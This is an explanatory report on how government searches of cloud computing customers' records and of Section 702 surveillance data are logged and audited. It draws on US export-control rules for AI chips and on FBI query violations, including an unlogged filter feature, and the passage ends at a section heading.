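# Logging and Auditing Government Searches of Cloud Computing Customers' Records

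## Compute customer records and how officials reach them

Cloud computing is the renting of processors, storage and networks in somebody else's data center. Compute customer records are the information the operator keeps about each customer to run the business: the customer's identity and owners, payment details, network addresses, which account started which machine, and the type, amount and duration of computing used. They don't include the customer's own code and data, but they can still reveal a lot about the customer's work. For example, a customer that keeps a thousand top-end AI chips busy for two months is probably training a large model.

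Governments have begun to write rules about cloud computing customers' records. Some rules make operators collect more information than they need for billing, and others move the records into government files, where officials can search them. Officials may search carelessly, or for private or political reasons, and the usual safeguards are logging and auditing. The agency logs each search, a supervisor approves sensitive searches beforehand, and auditors, inspectors general and courts examine the log afterwards. The computing rules are too new to have much of a track record, so outsiders have learned how such safeguards perform mostly from older kinds of data, above all the FBI's searches under Section 702. Under that 2008 US law, agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers without individual warrants.

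A demand is a legal order or request, served on a provider, to hand over records. A query is an official's search, using one or more terms, of records the government holds or can reach directly. For example, an investigator who suspects that a trading company in Singapore is renting AI chips on behalf of a Chinese laboratory could make a demand by serving the cloud operator with a subpoena for the company's account records, or run a query by typing the company's name into a Commerce Department database. A query log records who ran each query, when, with what terms, for what stated reason and with whose approval. An audit is a later check of logged queries against the rules. A transparency report is a count of demands or queries published by a provider or a government.

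### Why governments want to know who rents

Export control is currently the most active reason for officials to seek customer records. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, based on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. Under the *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, a seller needs a license to ship such chips to any company that is headquartered in one of those countries or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. A customer's street address is therefore little help in determining whether a sale needs a license, and records of who owns the customer are more useful.

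Renting left a gap in these controls. In January 2009 the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert. On that reading a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on the same chip in a third country. The Bureau set out to close the gap in November 2026. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI of every kind.)

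Cyber misuse of rented servers is a long-standing concern because an attacker can open an account, launch an attack from it and abandon it. The Department of Commerce (2024) gave malicious cyber activity by foreign customers as the main reason for a proposed rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The proposal also covers very large AI training runs, out of concern about models that could help automate tasks used in cyber misuse, such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords, or controlling hijacked machines remotely. The Department left the technical threshold for such models to later interpretive rules.

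### The US rules that create the records

Of the US rules, the 2024 proposal would create the most complete record of each customer. Its main provision, section 7.302 of Title 15 of the federal regulations, would require every US provider of "infrastructure as a service" to run a written Customer Identification Program. The term covers basic computing resources, including free trials, on which customers run software they choose. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain a name, an address, the places from which the customer will use the service, an email address, a telephone number, and the means and source of payment, including a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. A company would also have to give the jurisdiction it is organized under and its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over it or owns at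 least 25 percent of it.

The provider would also record network addresses, with the date and time of each access or administrative action. This access record is probably the most revealing item on the list because it shows when the customer's staff work and from where, and it keeps growing for as long as the account is open, unlike the name and card number fixed at sign-up.

The proposed rule would mostly exclude Americans. It would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. But a provider would first have to establish this with reasonable due diligence, and so would collect some identifying information on Americans. If a foreign founder living abroad owned a quarter of an American start-up, the provider's file on the start-up would include that founder.

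Providers would keep all this for at least two years after the account closes or is last used. They would also have to use encryption or other means to prevent third parties, and employees without a need to know, from seeing the records. These limits don't apply where access is lawful or otherwise consistent with the rule, so they restrict a curious engineer far more than an official with a subpoena. The Department of Commerce says one purpose of the records is "to facilitate law enforcement requests." Other sections of the rule cover foreign resellers (7.303), reports to the Department about the identification programs (7.304), compliance assessments (7.305) and reports of large AI training runs (7.308).

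The proposal was not binding when the AGORA database of AI law copied its text in March 2025, fourteen months after the Department issued it. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders on which the proposal rests. The two export rules of 2026 do not bring it into force either, because they amend Parts 732 to 774 of Title 15, and the identification program would be in Part 7.

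The first of those export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable or weaker chips. The Bureau used to presume that it would refuse licenses for these sales. It now decides case by case if the applicant supplies certain information, including a list of remote end users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The chip seller therefore gives the Bureau part of a foreign data center's customer list.

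The applicant must also describe how the recipient of the chips checks its customers and prevents unauthorized remote access. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, if the recipient rents out computing, the applicant must also verify that model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) will not pass to end users whom the license does not disclose. The Bureau and the other reviewing agencies read these files, and the Bureau reserves the right to confirm their accuracy by "any methods it deems appropriate." It expects only about 100 more applications a year, but a single list could name many customers.

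The second export rule applies to overseas data centers themselves. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another embargoed country or Macau. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a license then. A data center that already served such customers before the rule has 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

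Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the export rules' rating of chip speed. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000, so the threshold equals roughly 570 of the fastest chips that rule allows. It applies to the combined total across "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one. The alert advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

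The Bureau of Industry and Security requires operators to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership or control. To know whether it is above or below the threshold, an operator also needs per-customer totals of computing, sorted by the nationality of the ultimate parent and added up across sites. To use the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users, the operator needs to know what kind of work the customer is running. So although the rule is about licenses, it gives operators reason to hold nearly every type of compute customer record.

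The rule also amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which has long required parties to a covered transaction to keep their records for five years and produce them when the Bureau asks. The government receives other information without requesting it, including license applications. Exporters who ship chips to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand must also report to the Bureau to avoid a new license requirement for those countries. The Bureau mentions no central register of cloud customers in its summary of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these controls, generally keeps license applications from public release, so their readers are officials. Some of this may change, since the Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

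Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote customers "contestable." If the Bureau acts on those assertions, operators' old customer records become evidence.

### Three routes, and who can log each

An official can learn the same fact, such as who ultimately owns an account, in three ways, which differ in who could notice the access.

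| Route | What the provider can see | Who can log the access |
|---|---|---|
| Demand served on the provider | The order and the records handed over | Provider and agency, each separately |
| Regular report filed with an agency | Its own filing, but no later reading of it | Both for the filing; the agency alone for later reading |
| Query of a database the government holds | Nothing | The agency alone |

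When an agency demands customer records from a provider, each keeps its own record of the demand, and the two have different interests. If the agency says it served 400 demands and the provider counted 600, someone can ask about the other 200. The provider also has a chance to object or narrow the request before it hands anything over. Secrecy orders may stop it from telling the customer or publishing an exact number, but the provider still has its own copy of the paperwork, which a court or an inspector general can compare with the agency's.

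With a regular report, the government receives records before anyone has come under suspicion. For example, a licensing officer reads the January rule's list of remote end users to decide on a shipment of chips, and the list then stays in a government file. The provider can prove what it sent and when, but if another official opens the list a year later for an unrelated inquiry, the exporter that filed it, the data center and the customer have no way of knowing.

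Queries are the hardest searches to audit because they happen entirely on the government's machines. If the agency's software does not record who searched for what, no other record exists. The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data happened through such queries. Every safeguard that comes after the search, from audits to published counts, depends on the agency's own query log.

In practice the routes overlap. An investigator who obtains account records by a demand may load them into a searchable case system, where colleagues can query them for years. The provider's transparency report would show one demand, however many searches followed. Officials may also query records through a portal that the provider runs. Those searches run on the provider's servers, so the provider can log them. Whoever operates the system being searched can keep the log, so the choice of where to hold compute customer records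 affects oversight as well as engineering.

### Data centers under Section 702

Section 702 itself also covers data centers. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024 put approval, recording and audit rules for FBI queries into statute. It also widened the definition of "electronic communication service provider," the class of company that the government can compel to help with collection. The older definition covered telephone carriers, email services and similar businesses. RISAA added any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. A data center has such access even if it only houses other companies' machines.

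Section 702 authorizes the government to collect foreign intelligence by targeting foreigners abroad, within categories that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews each year. That does not make a cloud operator's billing file Section 702 data. But a foreign customer of a data center may be a target, and its messages about an account or an order of chips could then be among the communications collected. The data center would know that the government had compelled its help, much as it would know of a demand, but it would not see the queries that officials later ran on the collected communications.

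It is hard to judge from outside how far the government has used the wider definition. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined the question in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), published on April 2, shortly before that month's deadline for Congress to renew the law. They wrote that the government had reported keeping to its commitments to Congress and applying the definition "in a limited manner." This is the government's account of its own conduct, and the staff's summary of it does not give a number of companies. The board had too few members to vote on the report, and a fuller classified version went to the White House, the agencies and Congress. The limits also depend on officials' commitments to Congress. The statute's wording is broader, so a later administration could apply the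 definition more widely without a new law.

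## How FBI searches of Section 702 data broke the rules

Between about 2016 and 2021, FBI employees broke the rules in many of their searches of Section 702 data. The main public accounts are partly redacted court opinions and *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Both rely heavily on audits of the FBI's records.

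### What Section 702 collects and what a query must satisfy

Section 702 is part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on surveillance for foreign intelligence. Under the older parts of FISA, the government generally needs a court order for each person it wiretaps. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead submit a yearly certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the collected data. Once the FISC approves it, the agencies choose the foreign targets themselves and compel US communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. The agencies must expect each target to have foreign intelligence of a kind the court has approved. Officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section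 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an explainer from the anoni.net community.

The agencies collect Americans' messages when Americans correspond with targets. If a target exchanges emails with someone in Ohio, the agencies get both sides, which officials call incidental collection. The FBI receives only the messages of targets relevant to its open, full national security investigations, about 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024. The same share of the 2025 total would be nearly 13,000 targets, plus everyone who corresponded with them. FBI employees can search these messages without a warrant, including for information about Americans. A U.S. person query is a search with a term, such as a name or phone number, that identifies a U.S. citizen, permanent resident or organization.

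Every FBI query must meet a three-part test called the query standard. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and must use search terms narrow enough not to pull in other material unnecessarily. Until 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of a crime.

Suppose a target in Shanghai has emailed a chip broker in California about an order. An agent investigating the target could search for the broker's email address, because the known contact is a specific fact supporting the search, but could not search for the names of everyone at the broker's company just to see what came up. The test applies to what the agent knows before searching, so finding useful information does not justify an improper search afterward.

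### The violations of 2016 to 2021

The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) regularly reviews FBI queries and must report any violation it discovers to the FISC. For several years after 2008, its lawyers found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found more and more improper queries, and attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the query standard. Often the searcher had one general reason for checking a whole group, such as vetting its members for damaging information, and had not considered whether each name met the standard. Many of these searches were batch queries, in which a user runs many search terms as one action under one justification.

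Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and required the agencies to send the FISC separate rules for queries. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's rules, as its staff carried them out, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The statute requires rules reasonably designed to limit what private information about Americans the government keeps and shares. The court held that the FBI's rules could not meet this requirement because staff had run so many unjustified searches for information about Americans.

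The court also objected to the FBI's record-keeping. The three other agencies that receive raw Section 702 data (the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center) made their staff write down why a U.S. person query was likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI did not, which limited what NSD could check. Outside advisers to the court proposed requiring FBI employees to write down their reasons before seeing the results. The court approved of the idea, and in September 2019 it accepted revised FBI rules that included it.

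Improper searches continued in the meantime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2020) described an FBI technical specialist who ran background checks in Section 702 data between April and July 2019. The specialist searched for people who had asked to join the FBI's "Citizens Academy," an outreach program for community leaders, workers who needed to enter the field office to make repairs, and people who had come in to offer a tip or report a crime. In August 2019 the FBI ran the identifiers of about 16,000 people. NSD concluded that the searches were proper for only seven, who had ties to an investigation. The public version of the court's account blacks out what the 16,000 had in common.

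FBI staff also broke a rule about ordinary crime. Since 2018 the FBI had needed a FISC order before reading the results of a U.S. person query if the query was made for a criminal investigation unrelated to national security and was not designed to find foreign intelligence. The rule had an exception for threats to life. The FBI never applied for such an order. During one review, auditors found 40 searches for investigations into matters such as health-care fraud, gangs and bribery, and these had returned numerous Section 702 items. An analyst's batch query for domestic terrorism cases returned 33 more items, and the FBI could not confirm whether anyone had opened them. The FBI told the court that it had not used any material from these searches in an investigation or court case.

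In November 2020 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that violations were probably more widespread than it had believed, but it gave the FBI the benefit of the doubt and approved its rules for another year. Most of the improper searches took place before the FBI added the new requirement for written reasons to its software. The pandemic then stopped on-site audits, so the court had little evidence about whether the requirement was working.

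NSD went on finding serious violations from 2020 and 2021. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists four examples:

- a batch query of people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020
- queries of people suspected of involvement in the breach of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021
- batch queries of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- queries of members of Congress

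In all four cases, the searchers lacked specific facts suggesting that Section 702 data would contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime about these people. The racial justice protesters and the Capitol suspects came from largely opposite political camps, which makes a partisan explanation for the violations as a whole less likely, though any one search could still have had a political motive. In May 2023, the government released a court opinion about the searches on both groups. FBI officials replied that the violations came before corrective measures that began in summer 2021, according to *Court finds FBI improperly used surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects*, a report from the Atlanta public radio station WABE.

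Official accounts of the protest search differ on which data the FBI searched. The inspector general lists the search under Section 702. In its *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described what was apparently the same search, a batch query on June 19, 2020, covering 133 people arrested in the protests. But the court wrote that the query ran on data from other parts of FISA, which cover individual wiretaps, physical searches and business records. Either there were two searches or one account names the wrong data. The government had told the court that the query standard was practically the same for both kinds of data, so the search was improper either way.

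NSD first notified the court of that batch in April 2021, ten months after the FBI ran it. In the September 2021 order, the court demanded more than another round of training, including an assessment by the FBI of whether its current systems and practices complied with Section 702, according to a case summary by Haska (2024).

### Why the searches went wrong

The FBI and NSD disagreed about what the query standard meant. When NSD objected to a search, the FBI sometimes insisted, apparently at management level, that it had been proper. For example, from late 2016 to early 2020 one part of the FBI regularly searched FISA data for people named in homicide reports, including victims, their next of kin and witnesses. The FBI argued that a search for a homicide victim was reasonably likely to find evidence of a crime simply because the person was a homicide victim. It defended the protest batch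 by arguing that people under arrest had probably committed an offense. But evidence that a crime took place, which is at most what these arguments offer, is no reason to expect evidence of it in a collection of foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected both arguments.

The FBI's rules at the time did not spell out all three parts of the test that the government had described to the court. The court concluded that the government was "of two minds" about the standard and that the FBI's reading was "unreasonably lenient." It warned that other reforms would have little effect until this changed. For example, having a lawyer approve each large batch of searches may not help if the lawyers misread the standard too. NSD had also informally told the court that its future violation notices would leave out any disagreement by the FBI, even though notices that included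 it had helped reveal the split.

An analyst who followed the office's usual practice, which managers were prepared to defend, could easily have believed that these improper searches were lawful.

The design of the software caused other violations, because staff could search Section 702 data without knowing it. One FBI system let users search many databases at once, and it included Section 702 data unless the user chose to leave it out. In a system that the FBI showed the court in 2020, that choice expired after 30 minutes, and later searches included the data again. One analyst ran 110 queries for a research paper without meaning to search all the raw FISA data. Witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI had included the data by default so that staff would not miss signs of an attack. The FBI reversed the default in summer 2021, but the court pointed out that this could not prevent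 improper searches that staff meant to run.

Another default undermined the rule on ordinary crime. When a user tried to open the results of a U.S. person query, they saw a question about whether the search was only for evidence of a crime, with "No" already selected. If the user left it at "No" and gave any justification, even one unrelated to foreign intelligence, the software opened the results. The Justice Department later reported that in three months the FBI had run no U.S. person queries solely for evidence of a crime, which the court wrote "strains credulity." A hurried user could break the rule by accepting the default, and the FBI's records would then wrongly list the search as one for foreign intelligence.

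Batch queries multiply the effect of a bad decision, whether careless or malicious. An employee who wrongly decided that a campaign's donors were worth checking could commit thousands of violations with a few actions. This makes yearly totals hard to interpret, because a sharp rise or fall may reflect one person's decision. Large batches also produced many of the mislabeled queries that NSD found in 2021, most of which were searches for Americans that staff had not marked as such.

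For most of this period, FBI staff did not have to write down a reason for a search. The court expected that writing one would make them stop and apply the standard. But when the FBI changed its software in late 2019, it let users pick a broad justification from a menu, and the court doubted that this counted as a written statement of facts. The FBI did not require users to type an explanation for each U.S. person query until fall 2021.

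Well-meaning staff could skip the standard when nothing made them think about it. The lack of written reasons would also have helped anyone with a bad motive, because an auditor who sees only a name and a date in a log cannot tell a careless search from a search for a personal enemy. The inspector general and the court mostly describe misunderstandings and poor software design in these years, but because the logs recorded so little, their findings are weak evidence that nobody searched for personal or political reasons.

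### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the day after the House failed to pass a short-term extension (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026). Collection continues because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a transition clause keeps existing court orders in effect until they run out. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISC approved a new one-year certification in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

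Companies that help with the collection are still legally required to do so, although some commentators suggested that they might stop cooperating after the lapse. The transition clause also preserves the government's directives to them and their protection from lawsuits. The government can still ask the FISC to enforce a directive, and a company can still challenge one there.

The lapse also repealed the rules on FBI queries that RISAA had written into Section 702 in 2024. For now, they still apply in two ways. The transition clause keeps the old law in force, under FISC supervision, for orders that have not yet expired. The Justice Department had also copied RISAA's requirements into the FBI's own query rules, which the FISC approved in September 2024. The March 2026 order presumably approved similar rules, but the government has not published it. In a letter that became public on April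 30, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the order's release within 15 days.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target once the certification expires. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The rules for searching messages the FBI already holds would then be less clear. The transition clause preserves the statutory query rules only for orders still in effect, so the FBI could still hold the data after those rules stop applying.

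In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA Director wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702. Some supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before then because a renewal passed next year would be "a very different 702." Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, improving the prospects for privacy reforms. Advocacy groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026). Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, and the explainer *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*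 still described it as open on December 4.

The bills before Congress differ most on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. One House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant and narrow the definition of the companies that must help, which RISAA had widened to include data centers. A warrant rule would probably have blocked the search for 19,000 campaign donors if the FBI had obeyed it, because a judge would be very unlikely to find probable cause against all of them. It would not have stopped staff from searching Section 702 data by accident. The closest precedent is the 2018 requirement for a court order in ordinary criminal cases. FBI staff repeatedly broke that rule, and the FBI never applied for an order under it.

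## What a query log records and what escapes it

An auditor who checks a search months later usually has little evidence except the log entry, so the entry has to show who searched for what, why they thought the rules allowed it, and what records they took. Some FBI searches of Section 702 data left no entry because the software did not treat them as searches.

### The fields of a usable entry

The log entry below and the cloud customer it names, Larkfield Trading, are invented. An export-control analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security searches for Larkfield in the lists of remote end users that chip exporters file with their license applications.

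| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Searcher | Export-control analyst, staff number 4471 |
| Time | December 2, 2026, 10:14:32 |
| Exact terms | "Larkfield Trading Pte. Ltd." |
| U.S. person label | No (company registered in Singapore) |
| Data searched | Remote end-user lists filed since January 15, 2026 |
| Stated reason | A November license application lists the company as Singapore-owned. A shipping agent's tip of November 30 names a Shanghai laboratory as its real owner. Checking whether other applications list it. |
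| Legal basis | Review of a chip license application under the export regulations |
| Approver | Supervisor, staff number 2038, December 2, 2026, 09:52 |
| Number of results | 3 applications |
| Opened or exported | Opened 2; saved 1 customer list to a case file |

The staff number should belong to the person who wanted the information, who may not be the person who ran the search. For example, RISAA still allows a few FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime, mainly so that prosecutors can give defendants the material they are entitled to. FBI technical staff run these searches and pass on the results, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. An entry that named only the technician would not show who read the messages.

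The time lets an auditor check the order of events. In the invented entry, the supervisor approved the search at 09:52 and the analyst ran it at 10:14. If the log held only dates, the analyst could have searched in the morning and asked for approval that afternoon, and an auditor couldn't tell from the log. The order also matters for the written reason. Until September 2023, FBI staff could run a U.S. person query before explaining it, as long as they did so before opening the results. They now have to write the reason before they search.

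The log should keep the terms exactly as the searcher typed them. NSD counts a misspelled search term as a violation, because the FBI has no facts to justify searching for the term it typed. The log should also record any limits on the data searched, such as a range of dates or a type of case. NSD has found violations in which a lawyer approved a search with such limits and the searcher then omitted them. If the log kept only the search term, those searches would look as if they matched the approval.

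The stated reason is useful if it contains facts that somebody else can check. "License review" would fit every search the analyst runs. If the reason cites the tip of November 30, that tip should be in a file, where an auditor can look for it and see whether it mentions Larkfield.

The log records the legal basis separately from the reason for the search because an official can have a sensible reason for a search that the law doesn't allow. The FBI's software now prompts users for the purpose of a Section 702 search and blocks the search if they choose only "evidence of a crime". This can stop honest mistakes, but a user who picks the wrong purpose, deliberately or not, can still run the search.

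The approver field can also be just the searcher's own statement that a lawyer approved the query. Before running a U.S. person query, FBI staff type in the name of the lawyer who approved it and the date, but the approval itself is on a separate form, which an auditor needs to confirm the entry. Several witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI should build the forms into the search system, but the system is too old for that.

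The last two fields show how far a search intruded on anyone. Many FBI queries return nothing, and staff do not open everything that the others return. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) requires the government to report whether staff opened messages found by searches made only for evidence of a crime. From September to November 2024, the FBI ran 348 of these searches, and staff opened messages from 62 of them, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Without a record of what staff opened, an auditor could not tell which of the 348 searches were more intrusive. The FBI could not tell the court whether staff had opened messages found by some of its earlier improper searches.

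### What US and EU law require

RISAA requires the FBI to record at least four things about each U.S. person query: the search term, the date, an identifier for the searcher, and a written statement of the facts that justify the search. The FBI also records the U.S. person label, which an earlier law already required, and its software collects the approver's name.

Article 25 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, requires agencies to keep logs when officials collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. For consultations and disclosures, the logs must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. As far as possible, they must also identify the official involved and anyone who received the data. Agencies must give the logs to the data protection authority on request.

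Article 25 does not mention search terms or require officials to write out the facts behind a search. According to the directive's preamble, it should be possible to work out the justification from the official's identity, presumably by looking at which cases the official was handling. This test is much weaker than RISAA's, because an official with a heavy caseload could probably find some case to fit almost any search.

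RISAA's list mainly covers the search itself, while the EU's covers what happens to the results. From RISAA's four fields, an auditor of the invented entry would learn that analyst 4471 searched for Larkfield on December 2 because of a tip, but not that the analyst saved another company's customer list. The EU's fields would show that the analyst opened two records and where the copy went, but might not show the search term. Under the EU's fields, a search for a former spouse that found nothing might not appear at all, since the official would not have consulted any personal data. An agency needs both lists to detect improper searches as well as misuse of the results.

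### The FBI filter that left no record

A system logs only the actions its designers have defined as queries. Under FISA, a query is the use of search terms to find "unminimized" communications, meaning those that have not yet been through the agency's privacy procedures. This definition seems broad enough to cover any search box. It covered a feature in the FBI's main system for Section 702 data, but the FBI did not log that feature's use.

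The feature was part of what the FBI called an advanced filter function. An agent first chose a case file, or a target's phone number or email address, to bring up the relevant targets' communications. The agent could then choose from a list of "participants," the people who had been in contact with those targets, and review that person's communications. At least in the drop-down version, the list showed how many times each participant appeared.

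NSD eventually concluded that each time an agent selected a participant, the software ran a new query on the raw data with that person's account as the search term, though to the agent it may have felt like sorting an inbox by sender. If the participant was American, this was a U.S. person query, which needed a lawyer's approval, a written reason and a log entry. The software did not prompt agents for any of them.

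NSD learned of the filter in about August 2024 and promptly told the FISC. It spent several months working out whether using the filter counted as querying, and sent the court an interim report in December. In February 2025 it reported that using the filter did count. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 at NSD's direction and promised to notify the court before turning it back on. The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that the system records each use as a query and shows the standard prompts. Later that year NSD decided that the new version met the rules, and the FBI reactivated it. NSD informed the court.

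The repair could not recover records of past searches because the system had never logged each use of the filter. NSD told the court that it therefore had no historical data to check whether those searches were proper. NSD recognized that some might have concerned politicians, journalists or other sensitive subjects, or might have been made only to find evidence of a crime. It found no sign of this, but that is not very reassuring without a record of who selected whom.

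Reading the log would not have exposed the problem either, because the log contained nothing unusual. NSD's lawyers do not have access to the system, but they have watched FBI staff use it during office visits and training sessions, and have occasionally found features that break the rules. Auditors of any query log probably need to watch people use the software or test it themselves, because they cannot detect a missing category of searches by studying the logged ones.

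NSD thought that if an agent's original search met the query standard, most of the unrecorded searches that followed, though "not necessarily all," probably would have too. An agent who had lawfully called up a target's messages was only narrowing them down. In the earlier example, where a target in Shanghai emails a chip broker in California, an agent who picked the broker from the list would see messages that the first search had already made available. This is much less intrusive than searching for the broker's name in everything the FBI holds.

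But NSD's argument depends on the original search having been proper, and nobody can test the argument against actual uses of the filter. The reason for that search also concerned the foreign target, while the rules require a separate justification for a search aimed at an American. A list of everyone in touch with a target, with a count beside each name, could easily draw an agent's attention to an American whom the agent had no reason to investigate.

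*The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, by Brennan Center writers in Just Security, instead concludes from the same facts that the true number of queries is unknown, as is the overall share that obeyed the rules. The government reported 5,518 U.S. person queries by the FBI for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. Because the reporting year runs from December to November, the unrecorded searches affect both figures, and perhaps earlier ones, since it is unclear when the FBI began using the filter.

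They are right about the count. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched Section 702 data in the year after RISAA. If 1,500 of them had each used the filter to pick out four Americans that year, the unrecorded searches would have outnumbered the reported ones. No public evidence shows whether they used it that often. NSD may also be right that most of the searches were justified, since that depends on whether each search was proper rather than how many there were. But the missing count is itself a serious problem for oversight. Congress had required the FBI to record these searches so that lawmakers would not have to rely on this kind of estimate.

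### The March 2026 ruling on similar filters

The same problem came back a year later, apparently on a larger scale. On March 17, 2026, the FISC approved another year of Section 702 collection but objected to filtering tools that several agencies used. The opinion is still unpublished, and the privacy group EPIC sued for its release on November 24. The public knows about the ruling only from unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

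The talking points say that the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies," according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). The White House had until April 16 to correct the problems or appeal, and the Justice Department chose to appeal. A person familiar with the case told Nextgov/FCW that the ruling concerned tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to sift through raw data.

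In a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, an anonymous source described an advanced filter that helps analysts sort the large amounts of data a query can return. The filter is not aimed at Americans, but analysts could use it to reach a lot of information about them. The government did not count this filtering because it did not consider it querying. If this account is accurate, the agencies were relying on much the same distinction that NSD had rejected for the FBI's participants filter in early 2025.

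The court ordered the agencies to "re-engineer" the tools to follow the rules on queries for Americans' information, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a two-page summary for Congress that draws on the Times and Post reports, describes the FBI's tool as a second filter, similar to the one NSD shut down. It adds that the NSA and CIA reportedly use similar tools, and argues that all three agencies' published counts for 2025 are therefore incomplete. It also says the Justice Department had "seemingly" approved the FBI's second filter.

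It is hard to tell how serious the court thought the problem was. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. His letter is classified, so outsiders cannot check his description against the talking points. Wyden was urging senators to vote against a renewal without reforms, and the administration wanted a renewal without changes, so each had a reason to describe the ruling in a way that helped its case. The court's approval of another year of collection is weak evidence of how bad the violations were, because in 2020 it also approved the FBI's rules after finding widespread violations.

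Wyden has also warned about another classified matter connected with Section 702. Some news reports have confused it with the March ruling, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026).

The underlying disagreement is about whether sorting or filtering search results counts as a new query. If the first search returns messages from thousands of people, choosing one American from the list has much the same effect as searching for that person by name. Another view is that an analyst runs a query once and may then sort the results freely. People sort and filter search results all the time, and logging every click could bury auditors in trivial records. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search for Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved." She also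 said it was unclear how analysts using these filters identify particular Americans in the lists.

The designer of a cloud customer database could avoid much of this argument by logging every filter that names or selects a customer, and asking for a new reason only when the analyst moves to a customer the first reason doesn't cover. For example, the analyst in the invented entry might open a data center's customer list to look for Larkfield and then click on a different customer. The log should record that click, even if the analyst never types the customer's name.

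### Searches with the wrong label

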